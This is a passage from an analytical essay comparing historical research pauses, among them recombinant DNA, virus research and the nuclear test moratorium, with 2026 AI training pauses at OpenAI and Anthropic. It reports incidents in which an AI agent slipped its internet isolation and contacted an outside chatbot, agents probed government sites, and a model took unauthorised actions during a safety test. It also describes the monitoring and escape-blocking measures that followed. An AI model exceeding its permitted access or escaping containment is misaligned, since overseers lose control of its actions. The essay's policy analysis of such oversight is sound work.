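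The pause initially affected 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, but the agency made exceptions for ten of them over the next three years. It also had to decide which work the pause covered. In 2016 it concluded that the pause did not cover an American non-profit's plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly with a laboratory in Wuhan, because the resulting viruses were unlikely to be more dangerous to people. Critics still dispute that decision.

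During the pause, officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and held public meetings. The pause had no fixed end date and lasted more than three years, until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing experiments that might create a pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through the review, and many scientists thought it too narrow and too secretive. The procedure did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

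### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

By 1958 people in many countries were alarmed by radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October that year, and the Soviet Union stopped after two last explosions in early November. Without signing an agreement, each government announced that it would suspend testing while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva.

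The negotiators spent much of the time on verification. Seismographs could detect large explosions, but small underground ones looked like earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States began a large research programme on detection. American scientists also secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. France, which had made no commitment to pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

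President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium on nuclear testing, though it would give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing within weeks. Nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, up from 116 in 1958. President Kennedy said that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

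The nuclear test moratorium is the clearest historical example of what critics of an AI pause fear. Weapons designers kept working during it, so both sides had ideas ready to test when it collapsed, much as AI developers might have unused chips and algorithms when a pause ends. Monitoring could detect the tests well enough, but it gave no warning of the preparations for them. However, the moratorium stopped nearly all testing for 34 months, and the Geneva talks helped prepare the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A long halt with inspections might have done better, but the two sides never agreed on them.

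### How closely the older cases resemble AI

| Case | Who could do the work | Visibility | Commercial pressure | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of mostly academic laboratories | Low, because the work fitted on a laboratory bench | Slight in 1974 | Mainly for scientific credit |
| Virus research | A few specialised groups, many with US government funding | Low, though funders knew what they were paying for | Very little | Mainly for scientific credit |
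| Nuclear tests | Three governments, and later France | High, except for small underground tests | None on the governments | Intense |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese | Medium, because data centres are easy to find but their work is not | Very strong | Intense, between companies and between countries |

The halt on recombinant DNA resembles the AI debate in that the people closest to the work raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt. But Berg pointed out in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists of 1975 mostly worked for public institutions, whereas many of their successors had commercial interests. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waits can lose customers and investors, and any staff who own shares could lose money too.

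The virus pause was hard to define, as an AI pause would be, because the same experiment can both help with defence and create a danger. Officials could enforce the virus pause simply by withholding funding. But private investors fund most frontier AI, so a government would need a law or an emergency power to stop its development.

The nuclear case is the only one of the three with anything like the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and it also had a newcomer outside the arrangement. But presidents and premiers could stop tests with an order, because no private company owned the bombs. A nuclear test is also a single event that a rival can detect with a seismograph, whereas AI developers make progress through thousands of experiments that produce no such signal.

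### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the company's first pause, which stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face break-in in July and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

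That pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems and to monitor more of what its models did. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

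The Astra slowdown is the closest thing yet to a conditional pause that took effect. OpenAI's 2023 framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore acted on a warning sign it had named years earlier, while its competitors were under no obligation to wait. But it had chosen the sign itself and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, about five weeks after the slowdown became public. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*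 (2026).

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent training on a search task found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two points. These details come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, and the company's related reports, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

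OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its other products running during the pause. It abandoned the paused training run, even though that run already penalised attempts to escape, and planned a new one with more alignment work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Abandoning the run was a sacrifice, and it suggests that a pause can change what a company trains as well as when. During the pause OpenAI also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

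OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It restarted after 11 days. Three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This shows why a company's own confidence is a weak condition for ending a pause, though it doesn't prove that the restart was premature, since evaluators nearly always find something.

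Even the length of the halt is hard to determine from outside, which would matter to a rival that had agreed to stop for exactly as long as OpenAI did. OpenAI dates the halt from 20 September but announced it on the 25th, and KQED describes the decision to halt as coming hours after a disclosure on the 25th. If most of the work stopped only then, the pause lasted six days, though it may have begun in stages.

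The pauses did lead to some lasting rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company says it will stop training if the evidence is insufficient. Roughly the same thing happened after Asilomar, except that here the people who wrote the rules work for the company that has to follow them.

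### Anthropic's pauses

The day after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It did so because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system to block escape attempts.

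OpenAI's pause may not have persuaded Anthropic to pause. Both companies had alarming incidents in the same summer, and Anthropic may have stopped before OpenAI announced anything. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan describes them as competing to look more careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

No incident prompted Anthropic's later delay to pretraining, which Amodei announced on 30 November. It will last at least six weeks and was partly meant to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says Anthropic will wait longer if necessary. He also writes that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic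 would judge whether that condition had been met.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days, mentioned earlier, is only about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues.

A rough calculation shows how better algorithms and more computing power can make up for part of a delay. Suppose that pretraining takes three months, that better algorithms cut the necessary computing by two-thirds each year, and that a company's computing power doubles every six months. The same run started six weeks later would take about a quarter less time and finish less than three weeks late. Researchers can meanwhile keep improving existing models and preparing later ones, which presumably makes up for much of the remaining delay.

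The project expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait before a new model may help with research on stronger ones. Lifland projects that if the company kept to this wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait that applies to every model can therefore delay progress more than a longer one-time pause.

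Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that the delay was meant to hold one model to a higher standard of security and alignment, which the estimate does not measure. If the model is harder to steal or less likely to deceive people as a result, the six weeks were useful even if every other date stays the same. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic is moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could help whether or not those dates change.

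But the reply supports only a modest claim. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, six more weeks of it before dangerous AI arrives would remove about 11 percent of the later danger, while two or three days would remove less than 1 percent. To claim the larger benefit, Anthropic would have to show that it did much more safety work than it would have done anyway. It has reported some security repairs, but the new model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say how much better aligned it will be.

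Another commenter on the same post asked whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed the computing power for their later training anyway. Someone else replied that a false claim on this scale would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Both points are reasonable, and audited records of how the company used its chips would settle the question.

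Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Reuters, cited in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have agreed that the delay would hardly slow the company down. Still, the rise counts a little against the idea that investors will punish any company that waits.

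### What seven pauses can and cannot establish

Counting Anthropic's summer pause, these seven cases refute the claim that nobody ever stops. The company pauses also support the earlier guess that *q* is near 1 for a short pause inside one company, at least if "works" means that the company stops what it said it would stop. Scientists in many countries can pause their work for months if only a few experiments are at stake and they expect an answer soon. Rival nuclear powers paused nuclear testing for nearly three years without a treaty.

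Only the nuclear case offers much guidance on a long halt by the United States and China, and it ended badly. The seven pauses also provide little evidence about *b*, the harm from a failed pause, because only one of them clearly collapsed.

The effect of pauses on catastrophic risk is even harder to infer from the record. No catastrophe happened during any of the seven pauses, but that would probably be true whether or not pauses work. Suppose each pause covered a period with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and pausing either halves that chance or does nothing. All seven would then pass without a catastrophe about 70 percent of the time if pauses work and 48 percent of the time if they don't. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that pauses work should end up only about 59 percent confident. If the risk in each period was lower, which seems more realistic, the seven cases would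 barely change that person's confidence.

The list is also far from a random sample. Advocates of a pause often cite Asilomar and opponents the nuclear moratorium, and the choice of examples can make the record look better or worse. The list includes seven pauses that began and leaves out attempts that nobody joined, like the 2023 open letter's. The four company pauses are hardly independent of one another. They come from two firms in the same half-year, responding to similar incidents and the same public pressure, and most of what anyone knows about them comes from the firms themselves.

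OpenAI expects to pause again. Before it does, it could publish which work will stop, what it hopes to fix and which test results would justify restarting. Outside evaluators could then check whether the work stopped and whether the models behaved better afterwards.
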